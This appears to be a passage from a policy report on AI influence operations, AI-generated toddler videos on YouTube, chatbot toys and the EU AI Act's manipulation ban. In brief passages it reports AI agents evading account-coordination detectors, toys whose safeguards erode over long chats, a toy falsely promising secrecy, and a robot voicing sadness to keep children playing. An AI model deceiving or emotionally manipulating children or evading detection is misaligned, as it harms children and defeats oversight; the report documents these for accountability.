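Platforms can look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. Suppose every account shares one of 1,000 equally popular links each day. Two unrelated accounts have a one in a billion chance of sharing the same links three days running. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so about 500 pairs would still match by chance. Over five days, the expected number of chance matches falls to 0.0005.

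With this method, nobody has to decide which opinions are true, but platforms must monitor everybody's behaviour continuously. It can also flag real activists, who share the same links at the same time, and AI agents can avoid detection by varying their timing and wording. Schroeder and colleagues propose public audits of the detectors, along with optional filters that run on a user's own device so the platform doesn't learn what the user chose to hide.

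Requiring proof that an account belongs to a real person would make it much harder to run thousands of personas. But millions of people have no identity documents, and a database of faces or fingerprints would threaten everyone's privacy if it leaked. Dissidents and whistleblowers could be in danger if a government learned their names. One compromise is to use cryptography so that a trusted body can confirm to the platform that someone is a real person without revealing their name. Criminals could still hijack verified accounts or rent them, so Schroeder and colleagues suggest repeating the check from time to time.

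Schroeder and colleagues also propose an "AI Influence Observatory", in which universities, civil society groups and international bodies would pool evidence from different platforms. In a 2025 preprint, *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, they had wanted the United Nations to back it. An observatory could spot an operation that looks harmless on any single platform, but only if platforms share data about their users. They would limit the sharing to a few narrowly defined kinds of data. Even so, a false report that a protest movement consists of bots could discredit the real people in it.

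## Mass-produced AI videos for young children on YouTube

The mostly anonymous people who upload AI-generated cartoons for toddlers seem to want advertising money, whereas those who run propaganda sites and fake personas usually have a political aim. Many call their channels educational, and a parent who checks only the first few seconds of a video may not notice that the animals have extra legs or that the song gets the traffic lights wrong. YouTube's recommender system largely determines how many children see each video.

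### Elsagate

Disturbing cartoons reached toddlers well before AI tools could make them. In a 2017 scandal known as Elsagate, thousands of videos on YouTube and YouTube Kids, its app for children up to 12, showed Elsa from *Frozen*, Peppa Pig and other familiar characters in violent or sexual scenes. Uploaders used innocent thumbnails and tags such as "education" to get past the filters. YouTube responded by removing 150,000 videos and several hundred channels, according to Rachel Franz of Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children, cited in *AI ‘slop’ is flooding YouTube Kids* (Gioino, 2026).

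Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues later measured how easily a toddler could come across such videos (*Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, 2019). Their program ran 100 random walks for each keyword. In each walk, it searched for the keyword, picked one of the top ten results at random and followed random recommendations for ten steps. A classifier trained on about 4,800 hand-labelled videos flagged inappropriate videos along the way. When the searches named characters common in Elsagate videos, without any rude words, 3.5% of the walks included at least one inappropriate video, compared with 1.3% for other children's searches.

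The true rates may have been higher. The classifier flagged 338 videos, and the researchers confirmed that about 286 of them were disturbing. They also checked 300 of the 176,619 videos that it had passed and found that 1.6%, or about five, were disturbing too. If the same share applied to the rest, the classifier missed about ten times as many as it found:

176,619 × 0.016 ≈ 2,800

Five videos are a weak basis for an estimate, but even a share of 0.5% would mean about 880 missed videos. But the researchers defined "disturbing" broadly, as anything aimed at children aged one to five that deserved a PG rating or higher, including frightening injections and children hitting each other.

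By May 2019, 20.5% of the disturbing videos and 9.65% of the suitable ones in the hand-labelled collection had gone offline. The removal of suitable videos suggests that uploaders had deleted some videos themselves. *YouTubers Not madeForKids* (2022) found some disturbing videos still available in May 2022. Papadamou and colleagues suggest that YouTube relied heavily on viewers to report such videos, but toddlers can't report them.

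### The New York Times investigation

By 2026, people with no training in animation could make children's videos with AI. In February, The New York Times published an investigation of what YouTube recommended to young children. Lajka explains in *How generated AI videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* that the newspaper opened a private browser, watched popular channels such as CoComelon, *Bluey* and Ms. Rachel, and then scrolled through the recommended Shorts, YouTube's brief vertical videos, for 15 minutes at a time. Over several weeks it reviewed more than 1,000 videos, using YouTube's labels, visible errors and an AI detector to identify those made with AI.

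In one session after CoComelon's "Wheels on the Bus", more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated visuals. Fairplay's *YouTube: Stop ‘AI Slop’ for Kids* (2026) generalizes this result, claiming that 40% of the videos recommended after popular preschool shows contained AI content. But a 15-minute session fits only about 30 clips of 30 seconds each. If 12 of 30 clips were synthetic, the true share in similar feeds could plausibly be from 25% to 58%, and the newspaper may have reported this session because its share was unusually high. A private browser also has no viewing history, so a family's own feed could look different. Fairplay also cites a figure of 21% for low-quality AI videos among the Shorts recommended to new users of any age.

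The clips were presented as lessons on the alphabet or the names of animals. In a version of "Old MacDonald Had a Farm", a horse with two arms and four legs hatched from an egg. Other clips had garbled text or people with warped faces. None lasted much longer than 30 seconds, which left little time for a story or for the repetition that helps small children learn.

Some of the mistakes could be dangerous. Mother Jones' *This is your kid's brain on AI slop* (2026) describes a car song that includes the line "Red means stop, and green means right" and shows children riding without seatbelts and walking down a road among moving cars. In other videos, a baby eats honey, which can cause botulism, and swallows whole grapes, a choking hazard. Other mistakes are misspellings, such as "Conmecticut" and "Ribio Island" in a song about the American states. Errors sometimes appear only halfway through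 a video, so a parent who previews the start can miss them.

The Times sent YouTube five channels as examples. YouTube barred all five from earning advertising revenue and from appearing on YouTube Kids. It also removed three realistic-looking AI videos from YouTube Kids and deleted a video in which animals were chased and changed colour after an injection. Similar videos stayed up on the same channel. After Mother Jones and its publishing partner, The 74, asked about other examples, YouTube acted against at least seven channels and terminated two of them.

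Lajka reports that AI videos were easy to find on YouTube Kids, but none of the videos that Mother Jones describes were on the app.

### Explicit songs on supervised accounts

An Indian investigation, NDTV's *153 Songs In 30 Days* (30 October 2026), found a more serious failure, though it concerned older children. Journalists tested YouTube for three days, both signed out and through two supervised accounts, which parents can set up for children under 13. One account allowed videos suitable for ages nine and over, and the other for ages 16 and over.

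They found hundreds of songs in Hindi, Bhojpuri and Punjabi that described sexual acts in graphic detail. Some seemed to sexualise schoolchildren. On the stricter account, YouTube blocked a search for "adult songs", but searches for "18+ songs" and "non-veg songs" returned explicit songs. YouTube then offered two playlists it had compiled itself, each with more than 50 songs.

A nine-year-old would have to type those words to get the same results, so this part of the test shows that the filters failed, but not that YouTube offered the songs unprompted. But the journalists found most of the two dozen channels through recommendations while signed out. One channel had uploaded 153 songs in 30 days. Two AI detectors flagged all 16 songs that NDTV checked.

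By 5 November, nearly all of those channels were gone, according to NDTV, but many similar ones remained. YouTube said it had terminated the channels for breaking its rules on sexual content, but did not explain how the songs had passed its parental controls or why its systems had recommended them. Later that month, the Allahabad High Court gave Google and five other companies four weeks to explain how they keep minors away from explicit songs, according to Rizvi's *HC seeks response from Google, Meta on PIL against obscene songs*. The case also covers songs by human artists.

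### Why the videos pay

AI has made unsuccessful videos cheap to make. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI video costs $0.50 to make and earns its creator $1 per 1,000 views. The creator makes and uploads 100 videos for $50. If 99 earn nothing and one gets a million views, that one earns $1,000, which more than covers the cost of all 100. A studio that spent $5,000 on a video with the same number of views would lose $4,000.

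The best strategy is therefore to upload as many videos as possible. Jo Jo Funland, the channel behind the car song, posted more than 10,000 in seven months, or about 50 a day. Sesame Street has posted about 3,900 in 20 years, according to Mother Jones. Many creators use AI to come up with themes, write scripts, animate the videos and publish them automatically.

*Measured from the feed* (2026) estimates that large AI video services together produce about 6.2 billion videos a year, or nearly 200 a second. Most have nothing to do with children, and many never appear on YouTube.

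YouTube's recommender system can then show a new video to some viewers, measure how long they watch, and recommend it more widely if they keep watching. Creators can use the viewing figures to choose which videos to copy, without understanding what holds a toddler's attention. After enough rounds, the most successful videos will be those that toddlers find hard to stop watching, whether or not they teach anything.

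Toddlers can't recognise a false fact, read a label or file a complaint, so they do little to correct what YouTube shows them. X's ranking formula subtracts points when a user is likely to block or report a post, but a two-year-old gives little feedback except watch time, which looks like approval. The adult who might object is often busy. Allison Sims, a mother in Texas, told Lajka that she put YouTube on for her two-year-old while making dinner, using her own account. Her daughter soon learned to scroll through Shorts, and Sims only later found disturbing videos in the viewing history.

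The creators may not mean any harm. Syeda Jaria Hassan, who lives in Sargodha, Pakistan, used to teach at a Montessori school and now makes AI videos for children full time. A line such as "green means right" can end up in a video without anyone wanting children to believe it. Correcting it would take time and probably wouldn't bring in more views, so a creator who cares only about revenue has no reason to do it.

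YouTube's owner, Google, has its own financial interest in these videos. It sells the advertising on them, and Hassan uses one of its AI tools. Google is also investing $1 million in Animaj, a studio that makes children's videos with AI. Fairplay puts the annual revenue of the most-watched AI channels for children at more than $4.25 million, which would be a good income for a few creators but is very little for Google. YouTube could probably afford to stop paying such channels, although identifying all of them would cost more.

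### What is known about children's development

No published experiment seems to have tested how AI-generated video affects young children's development. The closest evidence comes from television. In 2011, the psychologists Angeline Lillard and Jennifer Peterson had 60 four-year-olds spend nine minutes watching a fast, fantastical cartoon, watching a slower, more realistic one, or drawing. Immediately afterwards, the children who had watched the fast cartoon did worse on tests of attention and self-control.

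Later experiments by Lillard and other colleagues suggested that the impossible events mattered more than the speed. This is a reason for concern about videos in which horses hatch from eggs. But the 2011 study had only about 20 children in each group and measured a short-term effect, so it can't show whether years of watching such videos cause lasting harm.

Toddlers also tend to learn less from a video than from a person showing them the same thing face to face, which psychologists call the video deficit. This undermines the claim that a 30-second alphabet clip is educational. It also makes errors in the clip less alarming, because a child may learn little from those too. Dangerous behaviour in a video is a greater concern, since a child could get hurt by copying it just once.

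Experts base many of the stronger warnings on what they know about child development in general. Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago who works on early learning, told Mother Jones that these videos risk "wiring the brain in incorrect ways". McCall Booth, a developmental psychologist at Georgetown University, suggested to the Times that children who get used to improbable events in realistic-looking videos may later find it harder to recognise fakes. Both ideas are plausible, but nobody has tested them on children who watch AI videos. Rachel Barr, also of Georgetown, said few studies had looked at how short videos of any kind affect young children.

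The American Academy of Pediatrics nevertheless advises parents to avoid AI-generated and highly sensationalised videos for young children. Parents don't need proof of harm to follow this advice, because a child loses very little by missing these videos.

The harm AI adds also depends on what children would otherwise watch. Hassan argues that television and other YouTube channels use plenty of visual effects too. Franz says that only about 5% of YouTube videos for children under eight are of high quality, though YouTube disputes this. If Franz is right, an AI video will usually replace another poor video, not an episode of *Sesame Street*. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would have to compare AI clips with human-made clips of the same song, length and pace.

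### Political messages

Tegmark's Omegas make series for every age group, including toddlers, but there is very little evidence that anyone has used AI videos to give small children political messages. For *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing*, Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 605 videos from TikTok, RedNote and YouTube with both AI-related and child-related tags. Experts checked them for 26 kinds of risk to children aged about three to six. Distorted bodies and dangerous behaviour that children might imitate were relatively common, while politically or socially sensitive topics and racial or cultural discrimination were much rarer.

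This is only weak evidence that such messages are absent. The researchers chose the videos by hand, so the sample can't show how common any problem is across the platforms. They also included only videos that their creators or the platforms had labeled as AI-generated, and someone spreading covert propaganda would try to avoid that label.

Political AI videos on YouTube seem to be aimed mainly at adults. *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* (Stan, 2026) describes channels that attract huge audiences with invented stories about the collapse of Democratic-run states. PragerU, a conservative media group that also makes school lessons, came closer to children's programming in 2025, when it worked with the White House on AI-generated videos of America's founders. In the videos, one founder repeats a modern conservative slogan about facts and feelings. But PragerU put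 its name on the videos and did not make them for toddlers.

Children's videos can spread social attitudes even if nobody intends it, though propagandists have little to gain quickly from an audience that can't vote for another 15 years. Mostafavi, in *Children often exposed to problematic clickbait during YouTube searches*, describes a University of Michigan study of 2,880 thumbnails that YouTube recommended after searches popular with children, such as "Minecraft". Nearly a third showed violence, peril or pranks, and a smaller share contained gender stereotypes. The study wasn't specifically about AI videos, but a model trained on similar material could reproduce the same stereotypes.

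### Labels, payments and removals

On 1 April 2026, Fairplay sent YouTube and Google a letter signed by 135 organisations and 102 experts. It asked YouTube to label all AI-generated videos, ban them from YouTube Kids, and ban those made for children from the main site. It also asked YouTube to stop recommending AI videos to anyone under 18, let parents turn them off, and stop investing in AI videos for children.

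YouTube replied that it already limited AI content on YouTube Kids to "a small set of high-quality channels" and was developing labels for the app. Franz objected that YouTube mainly acted against channels that journalists had named, although it had shown during Elsagate that it could remove videos on a large scale.

Carla Engelbrecht, who has worked on digital media for *Sesame Street* and collects examples of harmful AI videos, supports labels but worries that they would penalise people who use AI carefully. A complete ban would affect those people even more. Ending recommendations would target the business model more narrowly, because a creator who uploads 50 videos a day depends on YouTube to find the one that succeeds.

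In May, YouTube began detecting realistic AI videos automatically and made their labels more prominent. But Business Standard's *YouTube will now auto-detect and label AI-generated realistic videos* reports that for animated videos, the disclosure appears only in the expanded description. Most AI videos that reach children seem to be animated, and a parent in another room is unlikely to open the description. The labels also don't affect recommendations or payments.

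As of November, YouTube still had no setting that blocked AI videos. In *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It*, Oisin (2026) suggests limiting time on Shorts or paying for YouTube Premium, which removes AI-generated adverts. Neither would filter AI cartoons out of the feed.

Payment rules could do more, because most of these videos are made for money. *YouTube Explains Its AI Slop Policy* (McClure, 2026) reports that the platform allows AI videos but won't pay some of their creators. Since July 2025, YouTube's rules have excluded "inauthentic" content from payment, including mass-produced and repetitive videos. But enforcement is a problem. When the Times asked YouTube about five channels, all five were still in the payment programme.

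In January 2026, YouTube also terminated 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views, according to *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026). But people who make their own videos without appearing on camera complain that the crackdown has hurt them too. Their "faceless" channels can resemble automated ones, and they say the ranking now favours hosts who show their faces.

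YouTube has been testing a survey that asks viewers to rate on a five-point scale how much a video seems like AI slop. Viewers could easily mistake the work of a human creator who doesn't appear on camera for AI. The survey is also poorly suited to children's videos, because the young children who watch them most closely can't read the question.

### Courts, privacy law and age limits

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act makes it hard to sue a platform in the United States over a bad video, because it protects companies from liability for what other people post. Young people who say social media harmed them have therefore sued over design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll.

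In March 2026, in the first of these cases to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury found YouTube and Meta negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. The jury assigned 30% of the responsibility to YouTube, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, which makes its share $1.8 million. The companies argued that family problems and learning disabilities better explained her depression and other difficulties. A judge later refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. YouTube appealed in July, ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports.

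YouTube has since settled other cases before trial. One of these cases involved two teenagers who said they had started using YouTube as early as age three (Jones, 2026, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*). Thousands of lawsuits remain, and the next test trials should begin in March 2027. The first verdict did not concern AI videos and does not show that they harm toddlers. But if the courts forced YouTube to turn off autoplay for children, the change would affect both AI and human-made videos without anyone having to tell them apart.

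Privacy law affects what YouTube can earn from children. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal data from a child under 13. Google paid $170 million in 2019 to settle charges that YouTube had broken the law, and YouTube then stopped showing personalised adverts on videos made for children. In 2025, Google settled a class action over similar allegations (Batt and Dinçer, *August & September 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, 2025).

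Adverts that don't use personal data usually earn less, but lower pay can hurt careful studios more than AI channels. If pay in the earlier example fell by half, the AI creator's one hit would still earn $500 against costs of $50. The studio would need 10 million views instead of 5 million to recover its $5,000.

Age limits on accounts have a different weakness, because toddlers rarely have accounts of their own. Since December 2025, Australia has required YouTube and other large platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. But the rule does not cover YouTube Kids, and children can still watch YouTube without signing in or, like Sims's daughter, on a parent's account.

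## AI toys that talk with children

A conversation with an AI toy leaves no public copy for journalists and regulators to examine, whereas they can find a bad children's video and watch what the children watched. The next child to ask the toy the same question may also get a different answer. Parents who want to know what a toy tells their child have to listen in or rely on whatever records the maker lets them see.

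### How the toys work

Older talking toys followed scripts. Mattel's Hello Barbie, a doll from 2015, sent the child's voice over the internet to software that picked a reply from thousands of lines written by people. In newer toys, a large language model composes each reply, as Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the annual toy report of the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund. A microphone picks up the child's words, the toy sends them to a commercial model, and a speaker plays the answer. The toymaker can add filters and writes the system prompt, which might tell the model to act as a cheerful bear talking to a five-year-old.

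Most of the companies behind these models bar young children from their own chatbots. OpenAI does not allow anyone under 13 to use ChatGPT, but it lets other companies build children's products on its models if they keep minors safe. The Defender's *'Not for Kids'* describes a later PIRG report that found 20 AI toys on sale using OpenAI's technology. Google prohibits developers from using its Gemini models in products for under-18s, yet PIRG found toys that used them.

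How well a model treats a child depends heavily on whether it has been given the child's age. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested models with questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. Hints that the speaker was a child raised the models' safety scores by 8.6% to 46.8%, and stating the age raised them by a further 9.9% to 30.4%. Another language model did the scoring, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the results suggest that a toy becomes less safe if its model stops following the instruction about age.

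Makers may keep private copies of the conversations. Kurir's *Roditelji kupili detetu plišanu mačku* cites a January 2026 Wired report about Bondu, a talking stuffed dinosaur. A security flaw had left more than 50,000 conversations open to outsiders, along with children's names and dates of birth. Bondu's maker fixed the flaw after a warning.

### What the tests found

For the 2025 report, PIRG's researchers bought four toys, one of which could not stay connected to the internet. They asked the other three about dangerous objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. In the short exchanges, all three usually avoided mature subjects or gave little information.

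The toys differed more in longer conversations. Curio's toy rocket Grok, which is unrelated to xAI's chatbot of the same name, kept refusing. Miko 3, a small robot with a screen, remembered almost nothing from one question to the next, so a conversation had little chance to drift. Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Chinese company FoloToy, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. It described sexual practices in detail, including some that the researchers had not mentioned. It also said where knives, pills and matches are usually kept.

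OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, and FoloToy temporarily withdrew its AI teddy bear, according to CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025). *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that the bear was back on sale by December 2025, when PIRG found that it no longer explained sexual practices or how to light a match.

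PIRG tested seven toys in 2026 and found further improvement in Kumma, but not in the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row (ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk*). The GoLabs AI Panda also gave explicit answers, as well as a ten-point list of places to find knives, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

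Both makers sell these toys for children as young as three. The toys' answers suited a child at first but not later. The bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40, R.J. Cross of PIRG said in KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*.

One possible reason is that the system prompt makes up less of the model's input as the conversation grows. Suppose the prompt is 300 words long and each exchange adds 50. After 50 exchanges, the prompt is only 300 of 2,800 words, or about 11%. The panda made this worse by keeping conversations in its memory for at least a month, even after being switched off and on. A teenager could therefore weaken its safeguards, and they could still be weak when a younger sibling used the toy.

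Adults asked the questions in these tests, often persistently, and Murray and colleagues accept that a small child is unlikely to ask a teddy bear about "kink". The results show what the toys can say, but not how often children hear it. Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that reviews media for families, judged 27% of the answers in its own test unsuitable for children, though that figure also depends on the questions asked.

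A test that finds no harmful answers is weak evidence that a toy is safe, because the toy can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a toy gives a harmful answer to one question in 200 on average. A tester who asks 100 questions has a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of getting no harmful answers. If 10,000 children each ask the toy 20 questions a day, they will get about 1,000 harmful answers daily.

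### A government's position in a toy

The clearest political example comes from NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex*, which reported on a December 2025 test of five toys. One was Miiloo, made by the Chinese company Miriat and a top result among inexpensive toys in Amazon searches for "AI toy for kids". When the journalists asked whether Taiwan was a country, Miiloo repeatedly lowered its voice and said that the island was "an inalienable part of China". When they asked why President Xi Jinping looks like Winnie the Pooh, a comparison that China censors, Miiloo called the question "extremely inappropriate and disrespectful".

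The toy's answer about Taiwan is a documented case of a state's position reaching a children's product sold abroad. By contrast, researchers have found very little political content in AI videos for toddlers. A small child can't know that most people in Taiwan would dispute the answer. Few parents would think to ask a toy about Taiwan before buying it, so they could own one for years without learning how it answers.

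NBC News wrote that Miiloo at times indicated it was programmed to reflect Communist Party values. But the toy could give these answers even if nobody set out to influence foreign children. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity. The rules apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not govern what a toy in an American home says about Taiwan. But a developer that has already trained a model to comply has little reason to build another for export, and a toymaker that chooses the model for its price gets the political answers too. Futurism's *Bow to Your Leader* also treats these answers as a side effect of importing Chinese toys.

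The available evidence fits this explanation better than a deliberate campaign. The journalists raised both subjects themselves, while a propagandist would want a toy that brought up subjects like Taiwan unprompted. Tangermann (2026) reports in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* that when NBC News tested more toys in November 2026, some switched from English to Mandarin without warning. This suggests their makers did little to adapt them for foreign buyers. Miriat could help settle the question by publishing Miiloo's system prompt. If the prompt did not mention politics, the answers would probably come from the model or its filters.

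Even if the innocent explanation is right, the Chinese government deliberately wrote the rules that shaped the answers, although for a domestic audience. If many brands bought the same model, the government's influence could also spread through all of them at once. More than 1,500 AI toy companies had registered in China by October 2025, according to an Ars Technica article reposted on SoylentNews.

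Action against one kind of harm could also increase another. A toymaker that loses access to an American model may turn to a Chinese one, and parents may not notice the change. AFP reported that when FoloToy's Kumma bear returned to sale after OpenAI suspended the company, FoloToy's website listed a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Nobody has shown that the bear then gave political answers.

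A toy can also influence a child's beliefs without any government involvement. When its user age was set to five, Miko 3 answered a question about the Bible by saying that some of the stories may be based on real events and others are "more like tales". Curio assured parents in its app that its toys did not discuss "sensitive subjects", but its rocket also discussed religion, though more cautiously. Many parents would accept these answers, but others would want to discuss religion with their children themselves.

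### Whether children trust a talking machine

Children can follow a machine even when they can see it is wrong. In a 2018 experiment by Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues, children aged seven to nine had to say which lines were the same length. They got 87% right on their own, but only 75% when a group of small robots gave wrong answers first. About three quarters of the children's mistakes matched the robots' answers. Adults did not follow the robots. Some children may have repeated the robots' answers without believing them. But they could check those answers by looking at the lines, which they can't do when a toy answers a question about Taiwan.

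Researchers at the University of Cambridge published a study in March 2026 that observed young children and their parents playing with Gabbo, another Curio toy. According to the Ars Technica article, it was the first study of its kind with an AI toy already on the market. One girl told Gabbo that she loved it, and a boy called it his friend. But the toy was bad at taking turns in conversation, and the misunderstandings kept interrupting the children's games. Some children become fond of such a toy, as they do of toys that cannot talk, but these observations do not measure whether children believe what it tells them or how long the attachment lasts.

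An AI toy can tell a child that it loves them back. Fairplay's *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) argues that young children may learn to trust such a toy as they trust their caregivers. When a PIRG researcher asked how Miko 3 would feel if left alone, it said it would be "very sad". Sometimes it responded to "I want to play with my friends" by starting a music video. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had designed this behavior to keep children playing.

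Miko 3 offered a daily reward and displayed four suggestions after each exchange. The fourth was sometimes for content that required a $14.99 monthly subscription, so the company had a financial interest in what the child chose next. By 2026, the robot had largely stopped objecting when users left, and parents could turn off its chatbot.

At least one toy in NBC News' 2025 test told the journalists it would not "tell anyone else" what they said, although its maker's data policy suggested otherwise, according to Santa Clara University's *Bunnies That Switch Voices, Sunflowers That Claim to Be Cacti*. A child who believes such a promise may reveal more to the companies that receive the recording.

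### The case for learning

Toymakers present their products as educational, and there is some evidence that talking machines can teach. Ying Xu and colleagues had a smart speaker read a story to children aged three to six and stop to ask them questions. The questions improved the children's understanding about as much as questions from a human reader did. Murray and colleagues cite another study, in which a chatbot improved primary school pupils' results in English as a foreign language.

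Both systems had a narrow purpose, and an open-ended toy may not teach as well. Fitkol sells its B.B. Hue rabbit as educational, but the toy repeatedly misspelled "apple", according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons*. A reading toy also does not need to be a child's best friend. In a Common Sense Media poll, 22% of parents wanted AI toys to act as companions and 56% did not. Makers could keep most of the educational benefit by restricting a toy to stories and lessons that adults have reviewed, though it would then be more like Hello Barbie.

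Common Sense Media advises against AI toys for children five and under and urges caution up to age 12. Miko disputes that all such toys are unsafe. The company cites PIRG's finding that Miko's safeguards were the most consistent. It also cites internal tests in which its robot did better than general-purpose models, though outsiders can check these less easily than PIRG's finding.

### Removals and temporary bans

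Retailers have acted faster than most governments. By early December 2026, Amazon had removed toys from eight brands, including Miko and Curio, and now requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys, as Giella (2026) reports in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*. Amazon has not explained how it will decide which toys to approve.

California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to remind users they know are minors at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI. The Alilo bunny's safeguards began to fail after 20 minutes, long before a three-hour reminder would appear. In September, the state passed a four-year ban on making and selling certain companion chatbot toys for children under 16, starting on 1 January 2027. New York followed in November with a five-year ban on AI chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under, starting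 on 22 February 2027. Legislators in Pennsylvania have proposed a three-year ban.

The Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and six other companies in September 2025 to report on how their chatbots may affect children and teenagers. Such orders gather information and do not accuse the companies of breaking the law. The next month, senators from both parties introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, according to Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back*.

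China's internet regulator proposed its own rules for human-like AI in December 2025. Under the draft, services would need a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor, and would have to send any user a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The draft also called for training data that reflected core socialist values. Such rules could make Chinese toys less likely to foster dependence but more likely to give answers like Miiloo's.

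Whether an American state ban covers a toy depends on the age group the company intends it for, which can be unclear. Kumma had no stated age range when PIRG bought it in 2025, and Amazon still sells AI companions marketed to adults. Some packaging does not mention AI and uses phrases such as "interactive talking companion". The bans also do not affect toys that children already own.

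## The European ban on manipulative AI compared with US law

The European Union has banned certain kinds of influence by any AI system, whereas American bans on AI toys apply to a type of product. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits companies from selling or using AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit their vulnerabilities, in ways likely to cause significant harm. The Act also covers providers based outside the EU, according to the current text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The United States has no such general ban, and its constitution would make one hard to enforce.

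### What the ban requires

The ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- The AI system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
- The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They therefore make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
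- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets these terms. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. The Commission favours a narrow reading of the ban, partly because the fines are high.

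A subliminal technique works outside conscious awareness, such as by flashing images too quickly for people to notice. A manipulative technique undermines free choice, often by exploiting a psychological weakness. It can still count as manipulative if people notice it but can't resist it. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to commit fraud. A chatbot's factual mistakes usually don't count as deceptive if the provider has warned users and taken precautions.

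The ban can cover manipulation that nobody intended. The European Commission notes that a system can learn to manipulate people from its training data or because manipulation earns it rewards, and cites another paper by Carroll, in which simulated recommenders learned to shift users' tastes. But "merely incidental" manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider has taken suitable precautions. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pushed to add manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

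Material distortion means a substantial effect on behaviour, which can include how people form opinions. An authority only has to prove that the technique is likely to change people's behaviour or capable of changing it, not that it has already done so. The authority normally considers the effect on an average member of the affected group, but can consider a particular person if the manipulation is highly personalised.

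To make an informed decision, people need to know their options, the risks and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. The Commission takes from consumer law the principle that accurate information can still mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. The Omegas' truthful but selective news could therefore meet this part of the test.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The European Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort generally don't qualify. The harm must also have been foreseeable to the provider or the company using the system.

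Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It bans AI systems that exploit that vulnerability, materially distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. The system does not have to use a hidden or deceptive technique, and there is no separate test of whether it impaired an informed decision. One of the Commission's examples is a toy that offers children digital rewards for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. The Commission recommends caution where the evidence of harm to children is uncertain, but it does not object to products that hold children's attention without seriously harming them.

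### Four cases tested against Article 5

The following assessments are analysis based on the Act's wording and the guidelines, not reports of court rulings.

| Situation | Prohibited technique or exploitation | Material distortion | Significant harm | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading program that exploits trend-followers | Possibly deceptive | Likely for human traders | Possible if losses are large | Usually fails, but arguable |
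| Feed that shifts political opinions | Doubtful | Small on average | Very hard to prove | Fails |
| Chatbot slanted by its owner | Likely if the slant is hidden and misleading | Possible | Hard to prove for political opinions | Usually fails |
| AI videos for toddlers | Possible exploitation of age | Possible | Unproven, except perhaps for dangerous content | Usually fails, but the worst cases might pass |

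A program that drives up a price so it can sell to trend-followers gives them a misleading signal, even if it learned the scheme by itself. The trend-follower in the earlier example lost about 7%, or about €3,400 on a €50,000 investment. But the program's orders are genuine, so its owner could argue that it presented no false information. Article 5 also protects people, and many trend-followers are programs. Market-abuse law suits this case better because it directly covers misleading price signals.

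The political feed would probably not meet several of the ban's conditions. The European Commission treats personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion if the algorithm is transparent and users have some control over it. X publishes much of its ranking code and offers a chronological tab. It would also be hard to prove that someone made a decision they would not otherwise have made. The experiment on X found a difference between groups but can't identify whose opinions changed. An authority could reply that the feed only has to be capable of distorting behaviour, but the authority would still have to show significant harm.

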